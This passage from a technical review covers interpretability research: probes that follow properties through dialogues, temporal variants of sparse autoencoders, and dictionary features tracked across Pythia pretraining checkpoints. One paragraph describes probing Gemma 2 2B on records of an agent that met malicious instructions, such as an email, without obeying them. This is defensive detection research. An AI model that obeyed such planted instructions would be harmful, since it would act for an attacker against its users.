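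Attention may explain these failures. In Qwen, the share of attention going to old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model failed. Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to the attention on it. If one current value and three old ones match the question equally well, each gets a quarter of the attention. The model then gives an old value 75% of the time, even though nothing has erased the current one.

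Interventions support this account. When the question asked directly for the current value, redirecting attention to that value corrected most of the errors and left nearly all the correct answers intact. Stronger models also fail when the updates become complicated. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right current state for only 9 of 40 long operational logs, but for all 40 when the prompt stated it outright. The researchers did not probe this model's hidden states, so its errors could have a different cause.

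In this case the frozen probe was right even though the model's answer was wrong. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues fitted the probe on dialogues full of outdated values, with labels that matched the latest update. A probe that picked out any value mentioned would have done badly on that data.

### What a probe needs in order to track a change

The training text should include cases in which the property does not coincide with the things that usually accompany it, such as the expected answer, compliance with instructions or the speaker's opinion. One kind of exception is not enough. Lampinen and colleagues' probe worked on opposite day but then flipped on chakras. On Gemma 4 31B, one of von Klinski and colleagues' probes was almost perfect on all three of their tests for such confusions, yet scored 0.171 when the model played characters. Longer training texts can also help, though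 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a better probe design achieved nearly the same accuracy on long inputs with short training texts.

The chakra questions can't show whether a probe tracks the facts or the character's opinion, because by the end the two disagreed on every question. Questions on the same topic that the character answers correctly would separate these possibilities. A probe for truth should still score the factual answer higher on all the questions, while a probe for the character's opinion should do so only on those the character gets right.

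Researchers should also report results from both frozen and refitted probes, since either alone can be misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B the ally-and-rival game with 14 variants of the instructions. When probes were refitted on each variant's ally games, their AUROCs for truth in the rival games ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the bit. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On a harder task, in which a trained Gemma 2 9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the frozen probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

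A refitted probe also needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a user has given enough information for a model to complete a task. Probes fitted to single questions performed at or below chance in the middle and late layers of three of the four models. Probes refitted on dialogues reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but so did a classifier that only counted the words in the user's messages. The score is therefore no evidence that the probe found anything beyond the wording.

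An intervention can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Guo and colleagues added the difference between the probe's weights for the current value and for the wrong one to the final hidden state. In Qwen, this reduced the original errors by 39.5% more than a random change of the same size, and in Llama by 69.5% more. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but the researchers had to supply the correct value, so the result does not show that the model normally relies on that direction. A comparable test of the factuality probe would have to intervene before the model answers, at several points in the conversation, and on the same direction whose margin flipped.

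## Dictionary features followed through a text

A probe follows one property chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could follow thousands through the same text without anyone naming them beforehand. But researchers can read the result as a record of change only if each dictionary feature means the same thing throughout the text. An ordinary SAE also treats each token as independent of the others, as the theory section explained, so it matters how far real hidden states depart from that assumption.

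### How hidden states change along a text

Lubana and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on texts from the Pile, a large public collection. They first estimated how many directions the hidden states use at each position:

dimension = 1 / average of cos²(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are hidden states at the same position in two different texts. If the states were spread equally over four perpendicular directions, two random states would share a direction a quarter of the time, so the average would be 1/4 and the dimension 4. In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position, so an SAE with the same number of active entries at every position has more to describe later in a text.

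For comparison, the researchers built a stationary surrogate, artificial data with the same statistics at every position, by shuffling the order of the hidden states within each text. Every position then held a random mixture of early and late states. The dimension of the shuffled data stayed nearly constant, so the growth depends on position. Some of the growth may not come from new content, because the formula doesn't subtract the average state, so the result also rises if a component common to all texts shrinks. If that component falls from 80% to 70% of each state's squared length and the rest is unrelated, the dimension rises from about 1.6 to 2.0.

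The second measurement was the cosine similarity between each state and the states 5 to 20 tokens before it. The surrogate replaces each cosine with the average for pairs the same distance apart, so its values depend only on distance. The real cosines also varied with position.

Finally, the researchers measured how much of a hidden state they could reconstruct as a weighted sum of earlier states in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, these sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is unavoidable, because Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions and 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of random states. The researchers also fitted the weights to the current state, so the result measures how much of that state is already present in the context. This is an easier test than predicting the state in advance.

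In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found a similar pattern for single dictionary features, rather than whole hidden states. After a feature became active, later hidden states stayed further along its decoder direction than usual. This effect faded more slowly in natural documents than in texts spliced together from sentences of unrelated documents. The rate of fading also varied widely between features. Adding a feature's earlier activations to the SAE's output reduced the error on later tokens, but only when those activations came from the same document.

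### Features whose meaning depends on the text

Some dictionary features are active on a large share of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied those active on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the subspace these features span from the hidden states and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. The density therefore comes from the model's hidden states rather than from SAE training.

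Many dense features form pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, so the two features in a pair cover the two halves of one line. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to represent whatever the current text is about. Sun and colleagues call these features context-binding. In a text about a casino, one feature of a layer 12 pair was active on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference.

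To test the idea, they steered the model towards one member of a pair or the other as it continued a text. A second language model then judged which member's examples the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, the judge answered "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

This contrast is suggestive, but examples from the same text are easier to match because they share names and vocabulary with the continuation. A pair could also have a constant meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. In both texts above, for instance, one member might mark background information and the other a current event. Sun and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. If the meaning does change from text to text, a plot of the feature's strength won't show it. The last section described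 a similar problem, in which an unchanged factuality probe came to score false answers above true ones.

The set of active features can also change when the meaning seems to change very little. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun in phrases such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If features simply added up, the second phrase would keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". SAEs behaved almost this way on artificial data built from known features. But across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, typically 20–60% of the noun's original features switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

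Bolik and colleagues looked for the missing features in earlier layers, using the SAE from the layer where they had disappeared. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier in the computation. At the noun itself, about 80% of these now had encoder values close to zero, and few were strongly negative, so many features had dropped just below the level at which the SAE counts them as active. A feature that falls from 0.2 to 0 and one that falls from 20 to 0 both count as lost, so researchers who compare sets of active features should also report activation strengths.

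Some of the losses may also be correct. The word before "shovel" is "a" in one phrase and "yellow" in the other, so a feature for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. SAEs that keep exactly k entries can't pass the test, since every new feature has to replace an old one. Bolik and colleagues mostly used SAEs without this restriction and found similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

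### How far a label carries

Most people who follow a feature through a text rely on its automatically generated label. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested such labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change while the wording stays the same.

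Features carry over fairly well between sentences with the same meaning. Karne compared the sets of features active at the last token of each sentence in Gemma 3 27B and divided the number of shared features by the number active in either sentence. Averaged over layers, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase scored 0.39, while unrelated sentences scored 0.13. Changing only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence gave 0.73, and rewording an English sentence gave 0.63.

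Karne then selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
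| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so it probably overstates the gap between those languages and Serbian. It doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet, though, and at layer 53 the features were inactive on Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on Latin. One feature labelled "political leaders" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries. If a conversation moved from English into Serbian, the feature could switch off while the topic continued. Since Karne checked activations only at the last token, some of these features may still have been active earlier in the sentence.

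A feature's label can also hide its dependence on particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as signs of reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30–78% of them got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. Such a feature may track the word "wait" through a text more closely than it tracks reconsideration of a plan.

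### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis to handle the dependence between tokens directly. (Their conference abstract calls it "Temporal SAE", a name that now usually refers to the different method described below.) Each token gets two codes, which share a dictionary D:

ĥₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

The code pₜ is the predictable part. An attention layer compares the current token with all earlier ones and combines the earlier tokens' codes, giving more weight to those that match. The method then subtracts Dpₜ from the hidden state and passes the remainder through an ordinary sparse encoder, which produces the new part, nₜ. Training minimises

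Σₜ ‖hₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λ Σₜ R(nₜ)

The sparsity penalty R applies only to the new part, so the predictable part can use as many entries as it needs.

Suppose an English text switches to French. At the first French word, the French feature appears mostly in nₜ because the previous tokens contain no French. A few words later, the attention layer can supply the feature from previous tokens, so it moves into pₜ. Someone who looked only at nₜ, the sparse new code, would see the feature appear briefly and vanish, even though its strength in the hidden state had stayed the same. Following the feature requires adding the two codes together.

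Lubana and colleagues split Gemma 2 2B's hidden states on short stories into slowly and quickly changing halves. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.35–0.37. With the fast half, the predictable code scored 0.18 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.54. They also had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear changes of event and label where each event began. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event, and tended to group tokens by word.

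Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong analysis. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the codes for the subject and the verb hardly changed between versions in the predictable part, but it varied a lot in ordinary SAEs. They take the stable similarity as a sign that the predictable code keeps the correct reading available. But a code that mostly averages over neighbouring words would also give similar values for both versions, even if it did not represent the grammar.

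For dialogue, they plotted codes from 1,000 conversations in two dimensions. The predictable code separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a fairly smooth path through each conversation. Its tortuosity, a measure of how much a path winds, was about 2, compared with 25–30 for ordinary SAEs. Averaging over earlier tokens smooths a path almost automatically, so this result should be compared with a simple moving average of SAE codes. The word-grid experiment described earlier provided some causal evidence. Replacing the current word's position in the predictable code with that of another word shifted the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words, and no other code produced this result.

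In the researchers' own tests, reconstruction was about as accurate as with the best ordinary SAE. The normalised error was 0.139 against the SAE's 0.152 on stories, 0.139 for both on web text, and 0.152 against 0.149 on code. Training was less reliable, because the new part sometimes dominated and left the predictable part useless. This happened often with Llama until the researchers changed how they enforced sparsity. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant.

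### Keeping some features steady

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary encoder, which reads one token at a time, and change only the training. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, such as the topic, and leave the rest for details such as grammar. They train the high-level features to reconstruct the hidden state as well as possible on their own, and the full dictionary to reconstruct it more accurately.

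A contrastive loss keeps the high-level features steady. For each token in a training batch, it compares the high-level code with the code of the previous token in the same text and with codes from other texts:

loss = −log( e^same / (e^same + sum of e^other) )

Here "same" is the cosine similarity with the previous token's code, and "other" is the similarity with a code from another text. With just one other text, if "same" is 0.9 and "other" is 0.1, the loss is 0.37. If the code never changed, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The comparison with other texts therefore prevents the SAE from achieving a low loss with features that are always on.

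In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for standard SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump each feature makes between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state, so lower scores are smoother. The high-level features scored 0.10 and the others 0.15, which shows that the method separated steadier features from less steady ones. The dictionary as a whole was no smoother than one of the standard SAEs, as both scored 0.13.

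The researchers then joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features changed clearly at the boundaries, but some remained active in later, unrelated passages. The encoder has no memory of its own, so the hidden states in the later passages must have contained something that activated these features. It could be left over from the earlier passage, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, or something the passages have in common.

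What the SAE learns depends on which tokens the loss compares. When the researchers paired each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one, a probe on the codes became 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. Probes were worse at identifying both the topic and the question when the loss simply penalised differences between the codes of neighbouring tokens, with no comparison to other texts.

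The method assumes that important content changes slowly. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead. They train an SAE on the average hidden state of a whole message in a conversation, so it doesn't matter where in the message a feature is active. A version that also reconstructs single tokens has an error of 0.167 on those tokens, close to the 0.162 of an ordinary SAE.

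A feature can also stay steady through a text without following its meaning. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed cue words such as "wait" and tested whether SAE features could detect backtracking in reasoning without them. A Temporal SAE and a standard SAE each found less than 5% of the cases, while an SAE trained on averages of longer passages found 66%. But averaging produces one code for a whole passage or message, which can't show when something changed within it.

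### Learning how long each feature lasts

A Persistent SAE doesn't decide in advance which features should be steady. Its encoder produces an activation aₜ for each feature at each token, as usual, and the feature also has a state sₜ that carries over from one token to the next:

sₜ = r sₜ₋₁ + (1 − r) aₜ

The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from these feature states. Training learns a separate coefficient r for each feature, together with the encoder and decoder. If r is 0, the feature's state is its current activation. If r is 0.9 and the feature has been active at strength 3 for a long time, its state is close to 3. Ten tokens after the feature stops activating, its state is still about 1. Keeping an old activation lowers the training loss only if it helps reconstruct later hidden states, so r should end up high for features whose content lasts.

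Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was about 0.13, and 95% of features were below 0.45. Larger models had higher medians, up to 0.34 in the largest Pythia model. The distribution was almost the same whatever value the coefficients started from, although this doesn't show that the same features are slow in every run.

Luo and colleagues joined four sentences on different school and college subjects and measured how much more similar the feature codes were within a sentence than across sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 0.57 for the states of the slowest 1% of features and 0.14 for the high-level features of a Temporal SAE. It was only 0.03 for the slow features' momentary activations, so nearly all of their separation came from averaging over time.

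That makes a comparison with plain averaging essential. Luo and colleagues took a standard SAE, averaged its codes with r fixed at 0.9 for every feature, and trained a probe to identify the current subject. With the whole dictionary, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. But the averaged codes gave a poor reconstruction, explaining only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder. When the probe could use only 1% of the features, the Persistent SAE's slowest features reached 0.80, while randomly chosen averaged features reached 0.64. Learning the timescales therefore concentrates information about the subject in a few features, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

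In a further test, the researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on records of an AI agent that had encountered malicious instructions, for example in an email, but had not followed them. They fitted probes at the end of the malicious text and applied them unchanged to the next 350 tokens. Performance fell towards chance for probes on ordinary SAE codes but dropped less for a probe on the slow states.

The SAE's memory may not explain this. The slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues give as examples have coefficients of 0.77 to 0.92. Even at 0.92, a state loses half its value in about eight tokens, so almost nothing would remain after 350. Unless a few features have much higher coefficients, the signal must last mainly because the same features keep reactivating. Luo and colleagues name this reactivation and the decaying state as the two likely sources.

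### Costs and remaining assumptions

Luo and colleagues also trained all three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B with the same dictionary size and amount of data. Each could activate about 20 new entries per token.

| Method | Variance explained | Variance explained by the 20 largest entries | Nonzero entries the decoder reads per token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 72.9% | 71.7% | 20 | 76 million |
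| Temporal SAE | 70.2% | 68.1% | 20 | 76 million |
| Persistent SAE | 72.5% | 68.9% | 560 | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 62.3% | 29.4% | 3,678 | 1,112 million |

The result for Temporal Feature Analysis is much worse than in its inventors' tests, which found no real loss. The size of the loss is uncertain, because Luo and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and its training is sensitive to the settings. Its dependence on thousands of entries is less surprising, because it doesn't limit how many entries the predictable code can use. This makes individual features harder to follow, since a person can't inspect thousands of entries at every token. The Persistent SAE has a milder version of the same problem. Most of its extra entries are small remainders of earlier activations, which can make a feature look active after the model has stopped representing it.

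Each method also replaces the independence assumption with a narrower one. Temporal Feature Analysis still treats the new parts of different tokens as independent. A Temporal SAE assumes that neighbouring tokens share their high-level content, even where the subject changes mid-sentence. In a Persistent SAE, a feature fades at the same rate whether the text keeps to one subject or changes subject constantly.

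All three use one dictionary for every text, so they can only represent change as differences in how active its entries are. If a direction stands for the casino in one text and healthcare in another, they will show the same feature in both. Smoothing could make the problem harder to notice, because a steady line on a plot looks like a stable meaning. To check, researchers could repeat Sun and colleagues' steering test on the slow features, with comparison examples from other texts on the same topic. The examples would then share vocabulary with the continuation, so a high rate of "unclear" judgements would be better evidence that the feature's meaning depends on the individual text.

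## Dictionary features followed through pretraining

A model's weights stay fixed while it processes a text, so one dictionary works throughout. During pretraining the weights change, so researchers need one of the three rules from the theory section to match features between checkpoints. Four studies have tried these rules on public checkpoints. Xu and colleagues pass each SAE on to the next checkpoint, so each feature keeps its index. Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues fit crosscoders, in which checkpoints share one code. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fit separate SAEs and match their features afterwards. All four studied Pythia models, which makes it easier to see which findings depend on the rule.

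### Passing each SAE on to the next checkpoint

Xu and colleagues first posted their method, SAE-Track, in December 2024. In their main experiment, on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on the untrained model with 300 million tokens. The warm start reduced this to 5 million tokens for each of the next four checkpoints and 15 million for each one after that. They used every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that, 57 in all. The 57 SAEs took about 1.1 billion tokens in total, compared with 17 billion if each had been trained from scratch.

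The researchers then read the texts that most strongly activated the same entry at successive checkpoints. In the untrained model, an entry either responded to one particular token, such as "century", or looked like noise. Some of the token entries did not change. Many noisy ones gradually came to respond to a token or to a concept, such as user authentication, which includes both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". Other entries changed meaning. One responded at step 0 to the word "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training its top examples were all about companies.

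Xu and colleagues tracked how quickly features form using the measure described earlier, which compares the hidden states of a feature's top 25 tokens with those of random tokens. The measure was high from the start for token features, but for concepts it began low, rose gradually and levelled off. The warm start can't have produced this rise, because the measure is also computed directly from the model's hidden states. But the measure averages over 300 pairs of tokens, so the rise would look gradual even if each token's hidden state joined the group suddenly, at a different time from the rest.

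The decoder directions also settled in stages. Their cosine similarity to their final directions stayed low at first, climbed quickly and then flattened, and many directions kept moving after the feature's meaning had stopped changing. This movement is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the further training each new SAE receives rather than from the model. The directions could also understate how much the model changed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that an SAE's loss levels off early, while its decoder directions are still near their starting values. With a warm start, those values are the previous checkpoint's directions, so an SAE could reconstruct the new hidden states well while its directions lag behind the model's.

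Xu and colleagues also checked whether early features use up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. They trained the SAEs in reverse order, starting from the final checkpoint, and got similar curves. This answers the concern about capacity, but each SAE still inherits its directions from the one trained on the neighbouring checkpoint. Continuing to train an SAE on the same checkpoint would show how much its directions move while the model stays fixed.

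SAE-Track failed at one point in a small GPT-2 model. Early in that model's training, nearly all hidden states pointed the same way, so the measure of how much more similar a feature's own tokens are than random tokens dropped to almost zero for every feature. For example, if random tokens have a similarity of 0.99, a feature's tokens can exceed it by at most 0.01. The SAEs stopped tracking features around the same checkpoints. Xu and colleagues saw a severe form of this problem in only one model. They present SAE-Track as a tool for study and don't expect it to follow every initial feature to the end of training.

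### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from later in training. They used the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 dictionary features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. The crosscoders reconstructed activations at each checkpoint about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

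Their version lets a feature's shared firing pattern vary slightly between checkpoints. At checkpoints where the feature's decoder vector is short, the feature needs a stronger signal to count as active. It therefore may not fire on tokens where the signal is weak, but it can't fire on tokens outside the shared pattern.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards, some abruptly and some gradually. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features already existed at step 0.

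Features that emerged during training usually lasted. Most had a decoder length above the researchers' threshold at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, which would be present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%, if it lasted until the end. However, the share of checkpoints differs from the share of training because more checkpoints were taken in the early steps. A feature that lasted only from step 1,000 to step 34,000 would be present at 41% of the checkpoints but for 23% of the training.

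Ge and colleagues also report that a feature's decoder directions before and after about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. The direction rotated more slowly from then on, so the final direction still resembled the one just after the sharp change. That change is weaker evidence of a turning point than it looks, because the researchers measured it on emergent features, most of which had hardly begun to exist before step 1,000. Their decoder vectors were close to zero then, and the direction of a nearly zero vector means very little. This problem doesn't affect the slower rotation afterwards.

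Features that peaked later in training tended to be somewhat more complex. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme running through varied contexts), and the ratings correlated with the step at which the features peaked (r = 0.309), which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. A rule-based search in Pythia-6.9B found a clearer order. The 230 features that depend on the preceding token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The 827 that are active when a pair of tokens recurs and the 822 that are active throughout one kind of text arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense for the recurring pairs, because induction heads rely on previous-token heads.

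The model's loss fell a long way before step 1,000, even though few new features had formed. Ge and colleagues found that by then the model had closely matched how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur in ordinary text. They suggest that pretraining starts with a statistical phase, and that the model begins to learn features only once it has learned nearly all of these simple regularities.

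All of this treats decoder length as a measure of a feature's strength. The researchers tested this by training a probe at every checkpoint to predict, from the hidden state, when each feature in a small crosscoder was active. Probe error tended to be lower for features with longer decoder directions, with an average correlation of −0.867. This supports using length to measure how readable a feature's firing pattern is from the hidden state. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder's shared code, so the probes couldn't be used to detect whether the model's feature had once responded to different tokens.

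An appendix to the paper by Ge and colleagues describes several dictionary features that respond to long stretches of repeated text. Each exists for only part of training, starting abruptly as another stops, and at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one of them is present. The smallest dictionary contains three such features and the largest contains eight. Counting features as they appear and disappear would therefore give anywhere from three to eight, depending on the dictionary, for what looks like a single concept that slowly changed its firing pattern. The crosscoder equations predict this splitting, which Ge and colleagues describe as rare and mostly limited to features that are active on many tokens.

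### When a feature starts to matter

A feature can exist long before it helps with any task, so Bayazit and colleagues ask when it affects a particular one, subject-verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". Their ratio, described earlier, has the same form as the relative decoder norm, but it uses the size of a feature's estimated effect on this preference instead of its decoder length.

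A feature with an effect of 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.3 at the second scores 0.75, so it matters more at the second. With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the total. Because the ratio ignores signs, a feature that goes from helping by 0.3 to hurting by 0.3 scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect did not change.

The researchers trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from the 1B versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They picked checkpoints where accuracy or hidden states changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training (steps 64 and 2,000).

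To validate the ratio of effects, they ablated the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio ranked the features much as the actual damage did, with correlations above 0.92. Decoder length was less reliable. For sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The granddaughters of every customer", its correlation with the actual damage was 0.316 for the two earliest checkpoints, compared with 0.934 for the ratio. In OLMo the gap was smaller, and decoder length sometimes did slightly better.

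The features that mattered early in Pythia's training tended to detect specific pieces of words. One responded to "-ans", as in "vans", and the shares of its effect at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A feature for plural nouns for people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A preposition detector had almost all of its effect at the last checkpoint. Accuracy barely changed between the last two checkpoints, yet some important features were specific to one or the other, so a model can keep reorganising how it performs a task after it has learned to perform it well.

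BLOOM had separate features for different languages at first and more shared ones later. By the end of training, the ten most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese than they had earlier. Hindi and Arabic remained more separate, and many of the features Hindi shared with other languages were punctuation features.

Comparisons over time have to account for differences in how well the crosscoder reconstructs each checkpoint. When the researchers replaced Pythia's hidden states with those rebuilt by the three-checkpoint crosscoder, the loss rose by 0.03 at the first checkpoint and by 0.54 at the last. The later model starts from a lower loss, so its loss has more room to rise, but the crosscoder may also miss more of the information that model uses. The researchers also chose checkpoints around the jump in accuracy, so their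 study can't independently establish when the turning point occurred.

### Matching separate dictionaries by firing pattern

Stecher and colleagues trained a new SAE for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They ran all the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and paired features at neighbouring checkpoints, accepting a pair if the two firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. They call a feature a carrier if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

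By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were present. The definition of a carrier favours early features, because one that first appears at step 80,000 has only three checkpoints left and can't qualify. Stecher and colleagues point out that the early share grows under stricter definitions, reaching 100% if a carrier must be present at all six checkpoints, but that figure is guaranteed because step 1,000 is one of the six. If equal numbers of features appeared at every checkpoint and all were equally durable, a third of the carriers under the original definition would date from step 1,000. The observed shares are well above a third, so the definition doesn't account for all of the early concentration.

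Broad features lasted much longer than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 reached the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. A classifier that used firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features would be carriers also relied mainly on breadth. It ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time, but because carriers are so rare, only 4 of its top 37 candidates were carriers. Some of the advantage of broad features may come from the SAEs, since common features are easier to find again even when the model hasn't changed.

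To test whether the carriers matter, the researchers removed all of them at once, in every layer studied, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. They repeated this with two comparison groups of nearly equal size. The first group contained short-lived features at a similar place in the hierarchy, with about as many narrower features active within their firing patterns. The second contained "leaves", which have no such narrower features. The researchers matched the leaves to the carriers by layer and by how often they activated.

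| Change to the features | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Remove matched short-lived features | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Remove matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |
| Give carriers their decoder directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
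| Give carriers their encoder weights from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Brackets show 95% intervals. A rise of 0.90 nats means the probability of the correct token falls, on a typical token, to about 40% of its original value, compared with about 57% for the short-lived features. The intervals for these two groups overlap in the smaller model, so it is uncertain whether long-lived features matter more there. In the larger model, the carriers clearly matter more. But the rise in that model is larger for the leaves than for the short-lived features higher up in the hierarchy, which doesn't fit a simple account in which higher features matter more.

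Stecher and colleagues split the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clear labels, such as words that open a sentence, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91, with a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 respond to broken characters, fragments of East Asian text or the boundaries of HTML code. So fewer than 51 features are stable, important and easy to name.

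### What restoring an old direction tests

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which Stecher and colleagues kept the final model unchanged but replaced each carrier's decoder direction with the one from step 1,000. Each carrier was still active on the same tokens, but it added the old vector to the hidden state. This did slightly more damage than removing the carriers altogether.

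The "maison" example makes this result less surprising. Suppose training has again swapped the two features' directions. The hidden state is now (1, 3), and the readout for "est" has adapted to (0, 2), which keeps the score at 6. With the old French direction restored, the SAE rebuilds the state as 3×(1, 0) + 1×(1, 0) = (4, 0), and the score drops to 0. Removing the French feature instead leaves (1, 0), which also scores 0. Restoring the old direction does more harm than removing the feature because it also makes the unrelated feature look four times as strong.

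Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's firing pattern settles early and that later training works out the direction through which it affects the output. The transplant result is consistent with that account, but equally consistent with a rotation of the whole space that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, as in the example. The encoder result has the same ambiguity, because old encoder weights applied to new hidden states amount to a frozen probe. A better test would fit a map from the hidden states at step 1,000 to the final ones, pass the old directions through it, and then transplant them. If the damage disappeared, the directions would have moved with the rest of the space. Fourteen of the 51 carriers also had no counterpart at step 1,000, so they have no true old direction to restore.

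The way the researchers chose carriers is another reason for caution. They picked features with stable firing patterns, without considering directions, so one would expect the firing patterns to look more settled than the directions. If they had matched features by direction instead, the contrast could have been weaker or even reversed.

### An early turning point

Despite their different rules, the studies agree that much of the reorganisation happens early.

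| Study | Models | Checkpoints compared | What makes it the same feature | Timing of early changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia 160M to 1.4B, two GPT-2 models | 57 in the main run | Same index in the dictionary | Concepts visibly forming by steps 5,000–11,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia 160M and 6.9B | 32 | One shared firing pattern | Most features form from about step 1,000 |
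| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, 1B each | 2 or 3 | One shared firing pattern | Pythia's accuracy jumps between steps 64 and 2,000 |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia 160M and 410M | 7 | Correlation of at least 0.5 at each transition | 73% and 59% of carriers present by step 1,000 |

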